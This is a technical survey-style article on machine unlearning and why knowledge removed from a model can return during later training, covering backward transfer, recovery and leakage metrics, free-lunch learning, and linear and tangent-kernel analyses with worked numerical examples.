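# The return of unlearned knowledge when a model keeps learning

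## Forgetting, unlearning and how a return of knowledge is measured

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain parts of its training data. Developers may need it when a person invokes a legal right to erasure, when a publisher objects to copyrighted text, or when they want to release a model without knowledge that could help people do harm. Training a new model without the data would meet all of these needs, but that usually costs too much for a large model, so engineers edit the existing one instead.

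Owners often continue training a model on new material after removing knowledge from it. In a number of experiments, some of the removed knowledge then came back, even though the new material contained none of it. This may mean that the edit only hid the knowledge. However, a model that never saw the deleted data can also get better at it by learning related things. Distinguishing these cases requires terms from research on both forgetting and unlearning, and a measure that compares two models.

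### Learning one task after another

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, a large set of numbers. During training, the network processes examples and a loss function measures how wrong its outputs are. The training procedure then uses the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, to adjust every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The network uses the same weights for all the examples. When the examples arrive well mixed, the weights tend to settle on values that suit most of them.

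In continual learning, a model trains on tasks or datasets one after another instead of on a mixture of them. Nothing in the plain procedure keeps the weights near values that suited earlier tasks. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reviews the experiment that drew attention to the consequences. McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on 17 addition sums involving the number one until it had learned them thoroughly, then switched to 17 sums involving the number two. Within one to five learning trials on the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and by 15 trials the network got none of them right. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget the first, but gradually. The abrupt form is called catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of performance on earlier tasks that results from training on later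 ones.

French traces the damage to the shared weights, which also let a network generalise to examples it has not seen. A network therefore has to trade stability (retaining old knowledge) against plasticity (learning new things). Decades of work have not removed this trade-off, and *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists learning without forgetting among the major unresolved challenges.

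### Removing chosen data on purpose

Unlearning tries to make a model forget selected data, whereas continual learning tries to prevent forgetting. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) defines the unlearning problem as starting with a base model trained on a dataset and a request to delete part of that dataset. The part to be deleted is the forget set, and the rest is the retain set. An unlearning algorithm takes the base model and the forget set, often with a sample of the retain set to protect general performance, and returns a new model. The algorithm succeeds if the new model behaves much like one trained from scratch without the forget set.

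Exact unlearning means retraining the model from scratch on the retain set. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) describes this as conceptually simple but computationally prohibitive. Approximate unlearning aims for a similar model by editing the existing one, which takes less computation. A few of these methods, called certified unlearning, come with a proof that the result is statistically close to a retrained model.

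A few approximate methods recur in the experiments. One is gradient ascent, in which each training step raises the loss on the forget set instead of lowering it. The method doesn't limit how high the loss can go, and long runs can ruin the model's general abilities.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is a repair of that defect. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) derived it from preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. NPO keeps only the worse half of each pair and treats every forget example as an answer to avoid. For a question $x$ with answer $y$, write $\rho$ for the probability that the current model gives the answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. The loss is

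$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\rho^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where the average runs over the forget set and $\beta$ is a setting that the engineer chooses. Differentiating it gives the gradient ascent step multiplied by $2\rho^{\beta}/(1+\rho^{\beta})$. This factor equals 1 at the start, when the two models agree, and shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes improbable, so the push fades once it has done its work. With $\beta$ close to zero the fading disappears and, as *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes, NPO turns back into gradient ascent.

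SCRUB (SCalable Remembering and Unlearning unBound) uses the original model as a teacher and trains a copy to produce outputs that differ from the teacher's on the forget set and match them on the retain set. Other methods disrupt the network's internal activations, for example by pushing a middle layer's activations on forget-set text in a random direction while keeping its activations on other text close to the original.

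None of these edits follows the path that retraining would take, and the models they produce can differ from a retrained one in ways that a test on the forget set does not show. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) analyses this in a mathematical model where the full training data favour a shortcut feature and the retain set does not. Random labelling, which trains the model on forget examples with arbitrary labels, left the model dependent on the shortcut, and further training on the retain set did not fix this. Gradient ascent eventually reached the same balance of features as retraining, but it can take almost as long. The setting is simplified, but the result makes it less surprising that an edited model and a retrained one can perform equally well at release and diverge afterwards.

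### Backward transfer starts from the peak

Continual learning already has a standard number for what later training does to earlier knowledge. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, test the model on all $T$ tasks after each stage of training and put the results in a matrix. The entry $R_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after training stage $i$. The diagonal entry $R_{j,j}$ is then the accuracy on a task at the moment the model has just learned it, and the last row holds the accuracies at the end. Backward transfer is the average difference between the two:

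$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j}-R_{j,j}\right).$$

Positive backward transfer means that later tasks helped earlier ones, and a large negative value is called catastrophic forgetting. In one of their experiments, a network learned 20 tasks in a row, each using handwritten digits rotated by a different fixed angle. Backward transfer for an ordinary network was −0.08, or minus eight percentage points, with one pass through each task and −0.40 with five. Their own method, which stores some old examples and blocks weight changes that would raise the loss on them, scored +0.05 with one pass, a small gain on old tasks.

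Later papers have adjusted the formula, but their baseline is still the model's accuracy just after learning a task, or something higher. *FreeMOCA* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of malware detection, averages over every later stage and not just the last one. It also reports the positive part separately, with all negative values set to zero. On its main Windows benchmark, this positive part was zero for all ten methods compared. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reports backward transfer with the sign reversed, along with a forgetting score measured from the model's best accuracy on a task before the final stage.

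That choice suits research on unwanted decline but works badly for unlearning, where someone has lowered the score on purpose and the change of interest is a later rise. Suppose a model reaches 90% accuracy on a task, and unlearning then reduces it to 20%. The owner trains the model on other tasks, and accuracy on the unlearned task climbs to 65%. Backward transfer for this task is 65 − 90 = −25 points, which looks like ordinary, fairly mild forgetting. Recovery, the rise in performance on the forget set from its level just after unlearning, is 65 − 20 = +45 points.

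The two numbers fit together. If $u$ is the unlearning stage and $f$ the deleted task,

$$R_{T,f}-R_{f,f} = -\left(R_{f,f}-R_{u,f}\right)+\left(R_{T,f}-R_{u,f}\right),$$

or −25 = −70 + 45. Backward transfer is the recovery minus everything that unlearning took away, so it turns positive only when the model ends up better at the deleted task than it was before the deletion. A complete return to 90% would give zero. If an author reports only the positive part, every outcome from perfect forgetting to complete return gives the same zero. Averaging over tasks hides still more: in a sequence of 20 tasks with one deletion, a recovery of 45 points moves the average by about 2.4.

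### Traces, inference and restatement

A 45-point recovery shows that the knowledge came back, but not which of three possible sources it came from.

An unlearned model's weights may still hold traces of the removed knowledge. An edit can suppress an answer while leaving intact much of what produces it, and later training can then undo the suppression. Dehghani and colleagues describe image classifiers in which some approximate unlearning methods shift the final layer's decision boundaries, so the model stops naming the deleted class, while earlier layers still separate that class from the others. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) measured how accessible the removed knowledge remained in unlearned language models, then retrained them and tracked what returned. Models with more accessible knowledge recovered more and needed fewer training steps, with a rank correlation of −0.70 between accessibility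 and steps. After the analysis controlled for how well each model had seemed to forget and how useful it remained, the link between accessibility and recovery was still positive but more modest, at +0.33. The measure could rank models by how readily they recovered knowledge, but it did not show which facts would return.

The model may also infer the deleted fact from information it retains. For example, a person's birthplace, schooling and government employer can support a good guess at her nationality. Later training on related facts improves such guesses. Similarly, in image recognition, general visual features can be good enough to distinguish classes that the network never trained on. A deletion request does not normally cover all the information from which the deleted item could be inferred, so even exact unlearning would not prevent this kind of recovery.

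The new data may also contain the forgotten content, in which case the model has learned it afresh. Experimenters try to rule this out by design. Yoon and colleagues require that the later training set share no examples with the items whose return they test, and they use "benign relearning" to mean recovery under harmless data that does not contain the forgotten content. But two datasets can share no examples and still overlap in content. One of their test questions asks for the full name of an invented author born in Kuwait City on a given date. One of their harmless datasets includes a question about where that author was born, and the answer gives his full name and the city in one sentence. A model that learns this second pair has learned most of what the test question asks. Somebody therefore has to read the data as well as check that no examples are shared.

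Unlearning has failed only if the returning knowledge comes from traces left in the model. A model that had never seen the forget set would also draw inferences from what it knows and learn from what it reads, and the goal of unlearning is only to make a model behave like that one.

### Subtracting what a retrained model gains

It follows that a retrained reference can do the sorting. This is a model trained from scratch without the forget set and then given the same later training as the unlearned model. Leakage is the recovery of the unlearned model minus the recovery of the reference:

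$$\text{leakage} = \left(U_{\text{after}}-U_{\text{before}}\right)-\left(G_{\text{after}}-G_{\text{before}}\right).$$

Here $U$ and $G$ are the forget-set scores of the unlearned model and the reference, before and after the later training. The formula follows *When Forgotten Facts Return* (Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi, 2026), which applies it to knowledge graphs. Dehghani and colleagues subtract a matched reference for the same reason. In the running example, suppose the reference rises from 20% to 30%, a gain of 10 points with no erased knowledge in its weights to revive. Leakage is then 45 − 10 = +35 points. The original model scored 70 points above the reference before any later training, so half of the erased knowledge has leaked back.

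The subtraction is accurate only to the extent that the two runs match. Both models need the same data, in the same order, for the same number of steps, and the later data must not be chosen with either model in mind. The reference model must also train on the later data in a separate stage, rather than have it mixed into its original training. *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026) found that training on all data at once has a benefit over training in sequence, even when every batch comes from the same distribution, and this benefit would distort the comparison. The timing of the measurement also matters, because recovery can rise and fall during a run. Yoon and colleagues test after every training step within a fixed budget and report the highest value, which is fair between datasets as long as they all get the same budget.

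Even when the two models are well matched, the comparison assumes that inference and restatement help both equally. If old traces help the unlearned model learn a restated fact faster, the extra gain is correctly counted as leakage. Uneven scales are a bigger problem, because a ten-point rise from 20% to 30% may not reflect the same amount of learning as one from 80% to 90%.

The larger obstacle is that the reference requires the retraining that approximate unlearning exists to avoid. Retraining is practical for small models or for small additions to large ones, but elsewhere researchers often do without the reference. How much this affects the measurement depends on the material. Few outside clues point to facts about invented authors, and Fazel and colleagues cite Yoon and colleagues for the finding that a language model retrained without such facts recovers none of them under harmless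 fine-tuning. Where that holds, recovery and leakage are equal, so a missing reference matters little. Facts about the real world are related to one another, so the reference model can be expected to recover some of them too, and recovery alone will overstate how far unlearning failed.

### Why final levels belong in the report

Leakage compares how much two models' scores rise, so it depends on where each model starts. Some unlearning methods make a model do worse on the deleted material than the reference, which never saw it. Fazel and colleagues call this over-forgetting. If such a model rises from 5% to 30% while the reference rises from 20% to 30%, its leakage is +15 points, even though both finish with the same score. Leakage can also make unlearning look successful when the model barely forgot anything. If a model rises from 60% to 65% against the same reference, its leakage is −5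 points, but it finishes 35 points above the reference.

| Case | Unlearned model | Retrained reference | Leakage | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten, then regained | 20% → 65% | 20% → 30% | +35 | +35 |
| Pushed below the reference | 5% → 30% | 20% → 30% | +15 | 0 |
| Barely forgotten | 60% → 65% | 20% → 30% | −5 | +35 |

The final gap equals the starting gap plus the leakage, so a study that reports leakage and one gap lets readers calculate the other. If a study reports only leakage, readers cannot tell the first row of the table from a milder case, or the last row from a good result.

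The same difficulty arises when experiments without a reference rank methods by recovery. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) notes that the rise in accuracy is hard to interpret when methods start from different levels. The study therefore saved each model after every pass through the data during unlearning and ran the same relearning attack on each saved version. It then compared versions that had nearly identical accuracy on the forget set before the attack, and measured recovery by their accuracy on held-out questions afterwards.

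## What remains in a network after ordinary forgetting

Researchers have studied forgetting in neural networks since the 1980s, long before anyone tried to remove knowledge on purpose. They have tested how much old knowledge survives when a network is trained on new data or its weights are disturbed. In many of these tests, the network had kept more than its scores suggested. The results are relevant to unlearning because gradient ascent and similar edits also move the weights away from values that suited the old data.

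### Retraining on some items restores others

Hinton and Sejnowski described the effect in 1986 in a Boltzmann machine, a network whose units switch on and off with probabilities that depend on their connections. Their network linked written words to meanings. After they damaged it and retrained it on some of the words, it also improved on the words they had left out.

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, tried to explain why retraining a network on some of what it has forgotten also helps restore the rest, an effect they credited earlier work with discovering. Their network had 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units, and learned to answer one string of ten binary digits with another. They trained it on 100 random pairs for 1,300 passes, until it knew them all, and then on five new random pairs for 400 passes, which damaged its memory of the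 original 100. They then retrained it on 50 of the old pairs and tracked the error on the other 50. In the early passes, the error on the omitted pairs fell almost as fast as the error on the retrained pairs. The same happened when they retrained it on only ten pairs and left out 90.

Because no rule connects the random pairs, the network could not have worked out the missing ones from those it was relearning, so the gain points to traces of the original training. This isn't quite proof, because Hinton and Plaut measured the average error of the output units, which could also fall if retraining corrected a general bias towards the five new answers. They did not report results for a network that had never learned the 100 pairs, which would have shown how much that correction contributed.

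Their explanation is that each association is spread over many weights. Learning five new pairs shifts those weights, and correcting the errors on a few old pairs pushes them back towards their earlier values, which helps the remaining old pairs too. (The title refers to a second, fast-decaying weight on each connection, which let the network recover old memories temporarily without disturbing the new ones. The effect does not depend on it.)

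They also calculated how large the effect should be in a simpler network, with one linear output unit and no hidden units, after random noise has disturbed its weights. Each input digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A very small amount of retraining on one association then gives any other association, on average, a quarter of the benefit that direct retraining would give it. If 50 of 100 associations are in the retraining set, one that is left out collects 50 of these quarter benefits. One that is in the set collects 49, plus the full benefit of its own retraining. The ratio of the two improvements is

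$$\frac{50\times 0.25}{1+49\times 0.25}\approx 0.94.$$

With ten associations in the retraining set, the same calculation gives 0.77. These figures hold only at the start of retraining, and the transfer then shrinks. The figures also depend on how the inputs are coded. If the digits can be −1, 0 or 1 and average zero, two random inputs overlap less as the network grows, and the transfer between any two associations shrinks in proportion. But a larger network can hold more associations, so retraining a fixed fraction of them can produce the same overall effect.

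The calculation also assumes that forgetting pushes the weights in a random direction, and the result can reverse otherwise. In *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, Stone, Jupp and Friston (2008) studied networks that forget because their weights decay towards zero. They proved that relearning some associations then makes the network worse at the others. Earlier work on free-lunch learning had proved the opposite for linear networks under a different kind of forgetting. Whether the remaining items come back therefore depends on how the network lost them. An unlearning edit is neither random noise nor uniform decay, so neither result applies to it directly.

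Hinton and Plaut knew of no well-controlled study of the effect in people, but they thought a well-designed experiment should be able to show whether it occurs. They foresaw two complications. With enough training, networks tend to use separate units for unrelated items, and practising some answers might make them compete with the rest. Stone, Hunkin and Hornby reported such a study in 2001, in *Predicting Spontaneous Recovery of Memory*. Participants learned the letter positions on a nonstandard keyboard, and after a period of forgetting they relearned some of them. Their memory for the other positions also improved. A keyboard is a less strict test than random digit strings, though, because someone who knows which letter is on a key can rule that key out for the other letters.

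### Lost items that return quickly

An older way to look for surviving memory is to teach the lost items again and see whether they take less effort than new ones. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced this measure, called savings, in 1885. Hetherington and Seidenberg applied it to a copy of the addition network in which McCloskey and Cohen had found catastrophic forgetting, in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (1989). They trained the network on 16 sums involving the number one, then on 16 involving two, and it again lost most of the first set.

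After 40 passes through the second set, they retrained the network on the lost sums, mixed with sums involving the number three that it had never seen. Accuracy on the lost sums rose from 12.5% to 86.3% in three passes and to 97.5% in five. Over the same five passes the network did about as well on the new sums, so much of the early jump must have come from something the two sets shared, such as a general ability to add, rather than from memory of the lost sums. The benefit of having learned the lost sums before became clear only over the first 25 passes, when the network made significantly fewer errors on them than on the new ones. In a control run that began with both sets, neither was harder to learn.

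The new sums served roughly the same purpose here as a retrained reference. Without them, a reader might have attributed the whole rise to memory. Hetherington and Seidenberg's second example was a model that had learned to pronounce 2,897 one-syllable words. Training it on PINT for 20 trials raised its error on TINT, which has a similar spelling but a different vowel sound. Two trials on TINT then brought the error below its original level. The model relearned TINT quickly, but they did not measure how quickly it would have learned a comparable new word.

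Savings is also a narrower test than Hinton and Plaut's experiment, because the network is retrained on every lost item. Savings matters to the owner of an unlearned model if a little of the forget set ends up in later training data. It does not show that the knowledge would return if none did.

### Lost knowledge and lost access

Researchers can look for surviving knowledge in a deep network without retraining it, usually with a linear probe. They feed the network examples from the old task and record the activations of an inner layer. They then train a simple classifier, which can only take weighted sums of those activations, to predict the correct labels. Suppose the network's own accuracy on the old task has fallen from 90% to 40%, while the accuracy of a probe on its last hidden layer has fallen only from 90% to 85%. The hidden layer still separates the old classes well, and most of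 the damage is in the output layer.

*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (Davari et al., 2022) measured how well the best linear classifier trained on a network's features could perform an old task before and after the network learned a new one. On standard image benchmarks, networks with no protection against forgetting often lost little by this measure, even though their own answers on the old task had become much worse. Over long task sequences, they sometimes did about as well by this measure as networks trained with methods designed to prevent forgetting.

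In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu compared networks layer by layer and found that the layers closest to the output cause a disproportionate share of the forgetting. Methods that reduce forgetting mostly stabilise those layers. They also found that forgetting is worst when two tasks are moderately similar, because such tasks share internal features but use them for different answers. Very different tasks interfere less because they can rely on different features, and nearly identical tasks interfere less because they call for the same outputs.

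A high probe score can be misleading because the probe is trained on labelled examples of the old task and may succeed by using general features, which can separate even classes that were absent from the network's training. A fair test would run the same probe on a network never trained on the old task and compare the scores. A low score is also inconclusive, since the information may survive in a form that weighted sums cannot extract. Even when a probe finds real traces of the old task, it doesn't show that later training will reconnect them to the network's answers.

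*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng et al., 2025) argues that a drop in performance often reflects a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular kind of task. In controlled experiments with synthetic data, the first few training steps on a new task could disrupt this alignment while the underlying knowledge survived. Keeping the bottom layers fixed during later training substantially reduced the apparent forgetting. These results support the distinction between knowledge and access, but nobody had tried to make these models forget. An unlearning method that changes inner layers could damage the knowledge itself.

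Yang and colleagues (2024) observed recovery without separately testing the hidden layers. In *Reawakening Knowledge*, they fine-tuned language models on a set of documents, repeating the set in the same order. After each document's turn, the model's loss on it rose, as ordinary forgetting would predict. But the loss began to fall as the document's next turn approached, before the model had seen it again. This effect, called anticipatory recovery, was stronger in larger models.

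The documents never appeared together in one input, so the model could not have read one as a continuation of another. Training on the documents that come just before a given one seems to move the weights back towards a state in which the model predicts that document well. But this effect depends heavily on the fixed cycle, because the model had already learned each document on earlier rounds, always after the same neighbours. An owner who deletes a document and never trains on it again does not recreate these conditions. Anticipatory recovery therefore shows that training on other material can bring back forgotten text, but it gives little evidence of how often that will happen after unlearning.

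### Later tasks rarely improve earlier ones

Later training rarely improves performance on earlier tasks, as measured by backward transfer, even though so much knowledge survives. The malware study by Asadi and colleagues found no such gains on its main benchmark. In *Turning Back Without Forgetting*, Tiwari and Ji (2026) report similar results for language tasks. They studied prompt-based learning, in which the language model stays frozen and each task gets its own prompt, a short series of trainable vectors placed before the input. On sequences of 15 tasks with the T5-Large model, all seven existing methods had negative backward transfer. The worst lost up to 17 points, and the other six lost less than two.

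Those averages are weaker evidence than they look, because most of the methods freeze a task's prompt once the task is over, so later tasks have little chance to help or harm it. Tiwari and Ji also ran more direct tests, in which a later task could change an earlier task's prompt without restriction. Even related tasks did damage in these tests. Training on Amazon reviews cut accuracy on Yelp reviews from 60.3% to 48.2%, and on IMDb film reviews from 95.8% to 91.4%. But when they compared different ways of updating the prompts, the same two pairs showed small gains of 0.5 and 1.0 points under unrestricted updates. A third related pair, two question-answering tasks, lost four points in both experiments. "Little or none" is therefore a fair summary of backward transfer between these related tasks, but the results are too inconsistent to show that related tasks usually do harm.

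Consistent gains required a method designed to produce them. Tiwari and Ji's method selects earlier prompts that the new task seems likely to help, and changes them only in directions that their original training did not rely on. It produced average gains of 0.1 to 3.1 points across three models. When they removed the selection step, a gain of about two points with T5-Large became a loss of 1.8 points.

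Shan, Sun and Duncker (2025), in *Separating the what and how of compositional computation to enable reuse*, found positive backward transfer under more favourable conditions. They trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, on six neuroscience tasks. Each task is a series of stages, such as waiting, watching a stimulus and responding towards or away from it, and several tasks share stages. One part of their system identifies the current stage, and the network then uses weights specific to that stage, so tasks that share a stage train some of the same weights.

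When Shan and colleagues switched a network to a second task before it had mastered the first, its error on the first task kept falling, as long as the second task reused some of the first task's stages. A competing method, which keeps weight changes out of directions that earlier tasks had used, produced no such improvement. The result comes from small networks with components built for sharing, and the early switch matters because it left room for improvement on the first task.

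### Why a low starting point changes the odds

Positive backward transfer is rare, but this is consistent with the recoveries in the earlier experiments. Backward transfer counts from the peak, which can leave little room for improvement. A later task can raise an accuracy of 95.8% on film reviews by at most 4.2 points, but it can lower it by many more.

The loss function gives a more general reason. Suppose training has brought the weights to a point $w^*$ where the loss $L$ on the old task is at a minimum. The slope there is zero, so a small change $\delta$ in the weights alters the loss by approximately

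$$L(w^*+\delta)-L(w^*)\approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta,$$

where $H$ describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. At a minimum this quantity is never negative, so to this approximation any small step either raises the loss or leaves it unchanged. Now suppose forgetting has already moved the weights away by an amount $d$. A further step $\delta$ then changes the loss by

$$d^{\top}H\delta+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta,$$

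which is negative whenever the step undoes enough of the earlier damage without overshooting. With a single weight and $H=1$, a step of size 1 from the minimum raises the loss by 0.5 in either direction. From a distance of 3, a step of the same size back towards the minimum lowers the loss by 2.5.

This is a simplified picture. Training minimises the loss on training examples, but researchers measure accuracy on test examples, so a later task can sometimes raise test accuracy above its earlier peak by teaching the network something general. The picture therefore doesn't rule out gains like those of Tiwari and Ji. The formula also shows only that recovery from a low point is possible. Later training could instead push the weights further away, depending on how the new material overlaps with the old.

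The same reasoning may explain why protecting old directions helped in one study and not in the other. Tiwari and Ji started from prompts that had finished training, so further movement in those directions was likely to do harm. In Shan and colleagues' early-switching experiment, performance on the tasks was still below its peak, and the protected directions included some that could still have improved it. An unlearned model is also below its peak on the forget set, so low backward transfer scores from continual learning are no evidence that its deleted knowledge won't return.

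## Why linear models predict that erased knowledge returns

An unlearned model can regain the erased knowledge, but whether it does depends on the direction in which later training moves its weights. In a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, simple geometry gives that direction exactly. A linear model with two weights is enough to show how erased knowledge comes back. Much of the argument also applies to neural networks, with some approximations.

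### A model with two weights

A linear model with weights $(w_1,w_2)$ outputs $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ for an input with features $(x_1,x_2)$. Suppose the fact to forget has features (1, 1) and a correct output of 3, and a related task has features (1, 0) and a correct output of 1. The original model has weights (1, 2) and gets both right. A reference model is trained only on the related task, starting from zero weights. The task's second feature is 0, so gradient descent changes only the first weight and stops at (1, 0). The reference model outputs 1 on the fact, so unlearning should lower the original model's output on the fact from 3 to 1.

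The obvious edit moves the weights along the gradient of the model's output on the fact. In a linear model, this gradient is the input's features, here (1, 1), so the edit lowers both weights equally and stops at (0, 1). This is the smallest weight change that brings the output on the fact to 1, which matches the reference. But the edit also lowers the output on the related task from 1 to 0.

The owner then trains the edited model on the related task. Only the first weight changes, from 0 back to 1, so the weights become (1, 1). The fact's output rises to 2, although the training data did not contain the fact. The reference already gets the related task right, so the same training leaves it unchanged. Leakage is therefore 1, half of what the edit removed.

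An edit that moved the weights to (1, 0) would have lasted. It also brings the fact's output to 1, but it leaves the related task intact, so later training has nothing to repair. However, the change has length 2 instead of about 1.4, so an engineer looking for the smallest effective edit would not choose it.

### Moving back towards the original weights

The same thing happens with more weights and more examples. The weights that fit all the later examples exactly form a flat surface, which is the vertical line $w_1=1$ in the two-weight case. Gradient descent on the squared error only adds multiples of the examples' features to the weights, so it moves at right angles to this surface and ends at the point on it nearest to the starting weights.

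If the original weights $w^\circ$ also fit the later task, they lie on this surface too. The edited weights $w_u$, the end point $w'$ and the original weights then form a right-angled triangle, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\|w_u-w^\circ\|^2=\|w_u-w'\|^2+\|w'-w^\circ\|^2.$$

Training the edited model on any task the original model could do therefore moves its weights closer to the original weights, unless the edited model can still do that task. In the example, the squared distance falls from 2 to 1.

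A model can move closer to its original weights and still get worse at the fact. Suppose a different edit moves the weights to (2, 0). The fact's output is then 2, and the related task's output is 2 instead of 1. Training on the related task moves the weights to (1, 0), which is closer to the original (1, 2), but the fact's output falls to 1. This happens because the edit raised the first weight and lowered the second, and later training reversed only the increase.

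| Edit | Weights after the edit | Fact | Related task | Weights after later training | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the fact's gradient | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Leaves the related task intact | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Raises the related task's output | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | (1, 0) | 1 |

This reversal cannot happen when the edit follows a single fact's own gradient and the original model could do the later task. The fact then regains a share $\cos^2\theta$ of what it lost, where $\theta$ is the angle between its features and the directions that the later examples span. The share is a half at 45 degrees (as in the example), a quarter at 60 degrees, and zero at a right angle. The cosine is squared because the overlap determines both how much the edit damages the later task and how much of the repair reaches the fact. If an edit suppresses several facts at once, later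 training can weaken some of them further while the group as a whole improves.

Owners often train on tasks that the original model could not do. Suppose the related task's correct output is now −1. Training moves the edited model from (0, 1) to (−1, 1) and the reference from (1, 0) to (−1, 0). The fact's output falls to 0 in the edited model and to −1 in the reference. Neither model recovers anything, but the edited model's output falls by one unit less, so leakage is still 1. In a linear model trained to an exact fit, leakage depends on how the edited model and the reference differ on the later inputs before training starts, not on the later task's correct answers. If the two models already give the same outputs on those inputs, leakage is zero.

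### Free-lunch learning

The numbers in the two-weight example were chosen to make the effect visible. *Free-Lunch Learning* (Stone and Jupp, 2007) examines how often recovery happens when the numbers are not chosen to show it. The paper uses "free-lunch learning" to mean that relearning some forgotten items improves performance on the others.

The network is linear, with $n$ weights and one output. It learns two sets of associations perfectly, one of size $n_1$ and one of size $n_2$, where $n_1+n_2\le n$ so that the weights can fit them all. Forgetting then adds random noise $v$ to the weights. The noise is equally likely to point in any direction and is independent of the associations. Finally, the network relearns the second set until it fits that set perfectly again.

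Under these assumptions, Stone and Jupp proved that the total squared error on the first set is more likely to fall than to rise. The expected fall per association is

$$\frac{n_2}{n^2}\,\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2\,\mathbb{E}\|v\|^2,$$

where $x$ is an input. The expected error before relearning is $\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2\,\mathbb{E}\|v\|^2/n$, so relearning removes an average share $n_2/n$ of it. If the inputs also have no preferred direction, and both sets grow in proportion to the network, the probability of an improvement approaches 1.

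These predictions are for averages and totals. In a network with two weights and one association in each set, the probability that relearning one association improved the other was only 0.68. In 1,000 simulated runs, the average gain was close to the predicted half, but in some runs the other association got worse. With 100 weights and 50 associations in each set, the average gain was about the same and the runs varied much less.

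In large networks, improvement is nearly certain for the first set as a whole but much less predictable for a single item in it. Let $a$ be the part of the item's error that relearning repairs and $b$ the part that it leaves. The squared error goes from $(a+b)^2$ to $b^2$, so it increases if $b$ had been cancelling more than half of $a$. When the relearned set is half the size of the network, $a$ and $b$ are about equally large on average, and the item improves with probability about 0.65, however large the network is. Someone who asked for one record to be deleted would therefore learn little about that record from a theorem about the total error.

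The share $n_2/n$ also shrinks when a network has many spare weights. If a network with 100 weights relearns 90 associations, the expected gain is 0.90 in Stone and Jupp's units, but with 1,000 weights it is 0.09. These figures assume random inputs, which barely overlap in a large network, so they don't show that the effect is negligible in a language model with billions of weights. Jupp and Stone (2008), in *Free-lunch learning and directional distributions in artificial neural networks*, dropped that assumption and kept only the random noise. For any given inputs, the expected gain is then proportional to the squared overlap between the omitted inputs and the directions that the relearned inputs span. Related facts can overlap a great deal even in a very large network.

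Because of this overlap, relearning one item can restore another even when neither can be inferred from the other. Stone and Jupp give the example of a person who learns French and unicycling, then forgets both. If the two skills share neurons, relearning to unicycle could improve the person's French. They also proved that learning entirely new associations restores less of the forgotten knowledge, on average, than relearning old ones. The correct answers for the new associations have no connection with the original weights, so fitting them can move the weights away from their original values as well as back towards them.

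Stone and colleagues proved the opposite result for decay, which multiplies every weight by the same factor $r$. Relearning the second set restores the missing part of its outputs but also changes the outputs for the first set. Because the two sets are unrelated, this change is as likely to have the wrong sign as the right one. On average, it raises the squared error in proportion to $(1-r)^2$. The weights still move closer to their original values, so Pythagoras' theorem alone cannot guarantee recovery. In simulations with 100 weights and two sets of 50 associations, the average damage followed the predicted curve.

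Jupp and Stone showed that the average damage occurs whenever reversing the signs of all the first set's targets leaves their distribution unchanged, whatever the other data are. Related facts can easily break this symmetry. In the two-weight example, halving the original weights gives (0.5, 1) and an output of 1.5 on the fact. Training on the related task then changes the weights to (1, 1) and raises that output to 2. So weight decay prevents recovery on average when the items are unrelated, but it does not keep every deleted fact from returning.

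### Overlap times error

For small changes in its weights, a neural network's output is nearly linear: a change $\delta$ alters the output for an input $x$ by about $g(x)\cdot\delta$, where $g(x)$ is the gradient of that output with respect to the weights. Gradients therefore take the place of features in the argument. The overlaps $g(x)\cdot g(x')$ between pairs of examples form a table called the tangent kernel, which can be used to predict how training on one example changes the output on another. Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2020) used this kernel to study how learning one task disturbs another in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*.

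Fazel and colleagues apply the same mathematics to training after unlearning. Let $r$ be the edited model's errors on the later examples, meaning output minus target. Let $K$ contain the overlaps among those examples and $k_f$ their overlaps with the forgotten fact. Later training then changes the fact's output by approximately

$$\Delta f=-k_f^{\top}(K+sI)^{-1}r,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $s$ is a number that falls as training lengthens. With a single later example, this reduces to $-cr/(k+s)$, where $c$ is the example's overlap with the fact and $k$ its overlap with itself. In the two-weight example, $c=1$, $k=1$ and $r=-1$. Training to an exact fit means $s=0$, and the fact's output rises by 1, as before.

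Overlap and error are multiplied, so training on similar data brings nothing back if there is no error to correct. After the lasting edit to (1, 0), the related task overlaps with the fact as much as before, but its error is zero, so the fact stays erased. Later data are therefore risky only if they are similar to the fact and the edit also made the model worse at them, or at least different from the reference on them.

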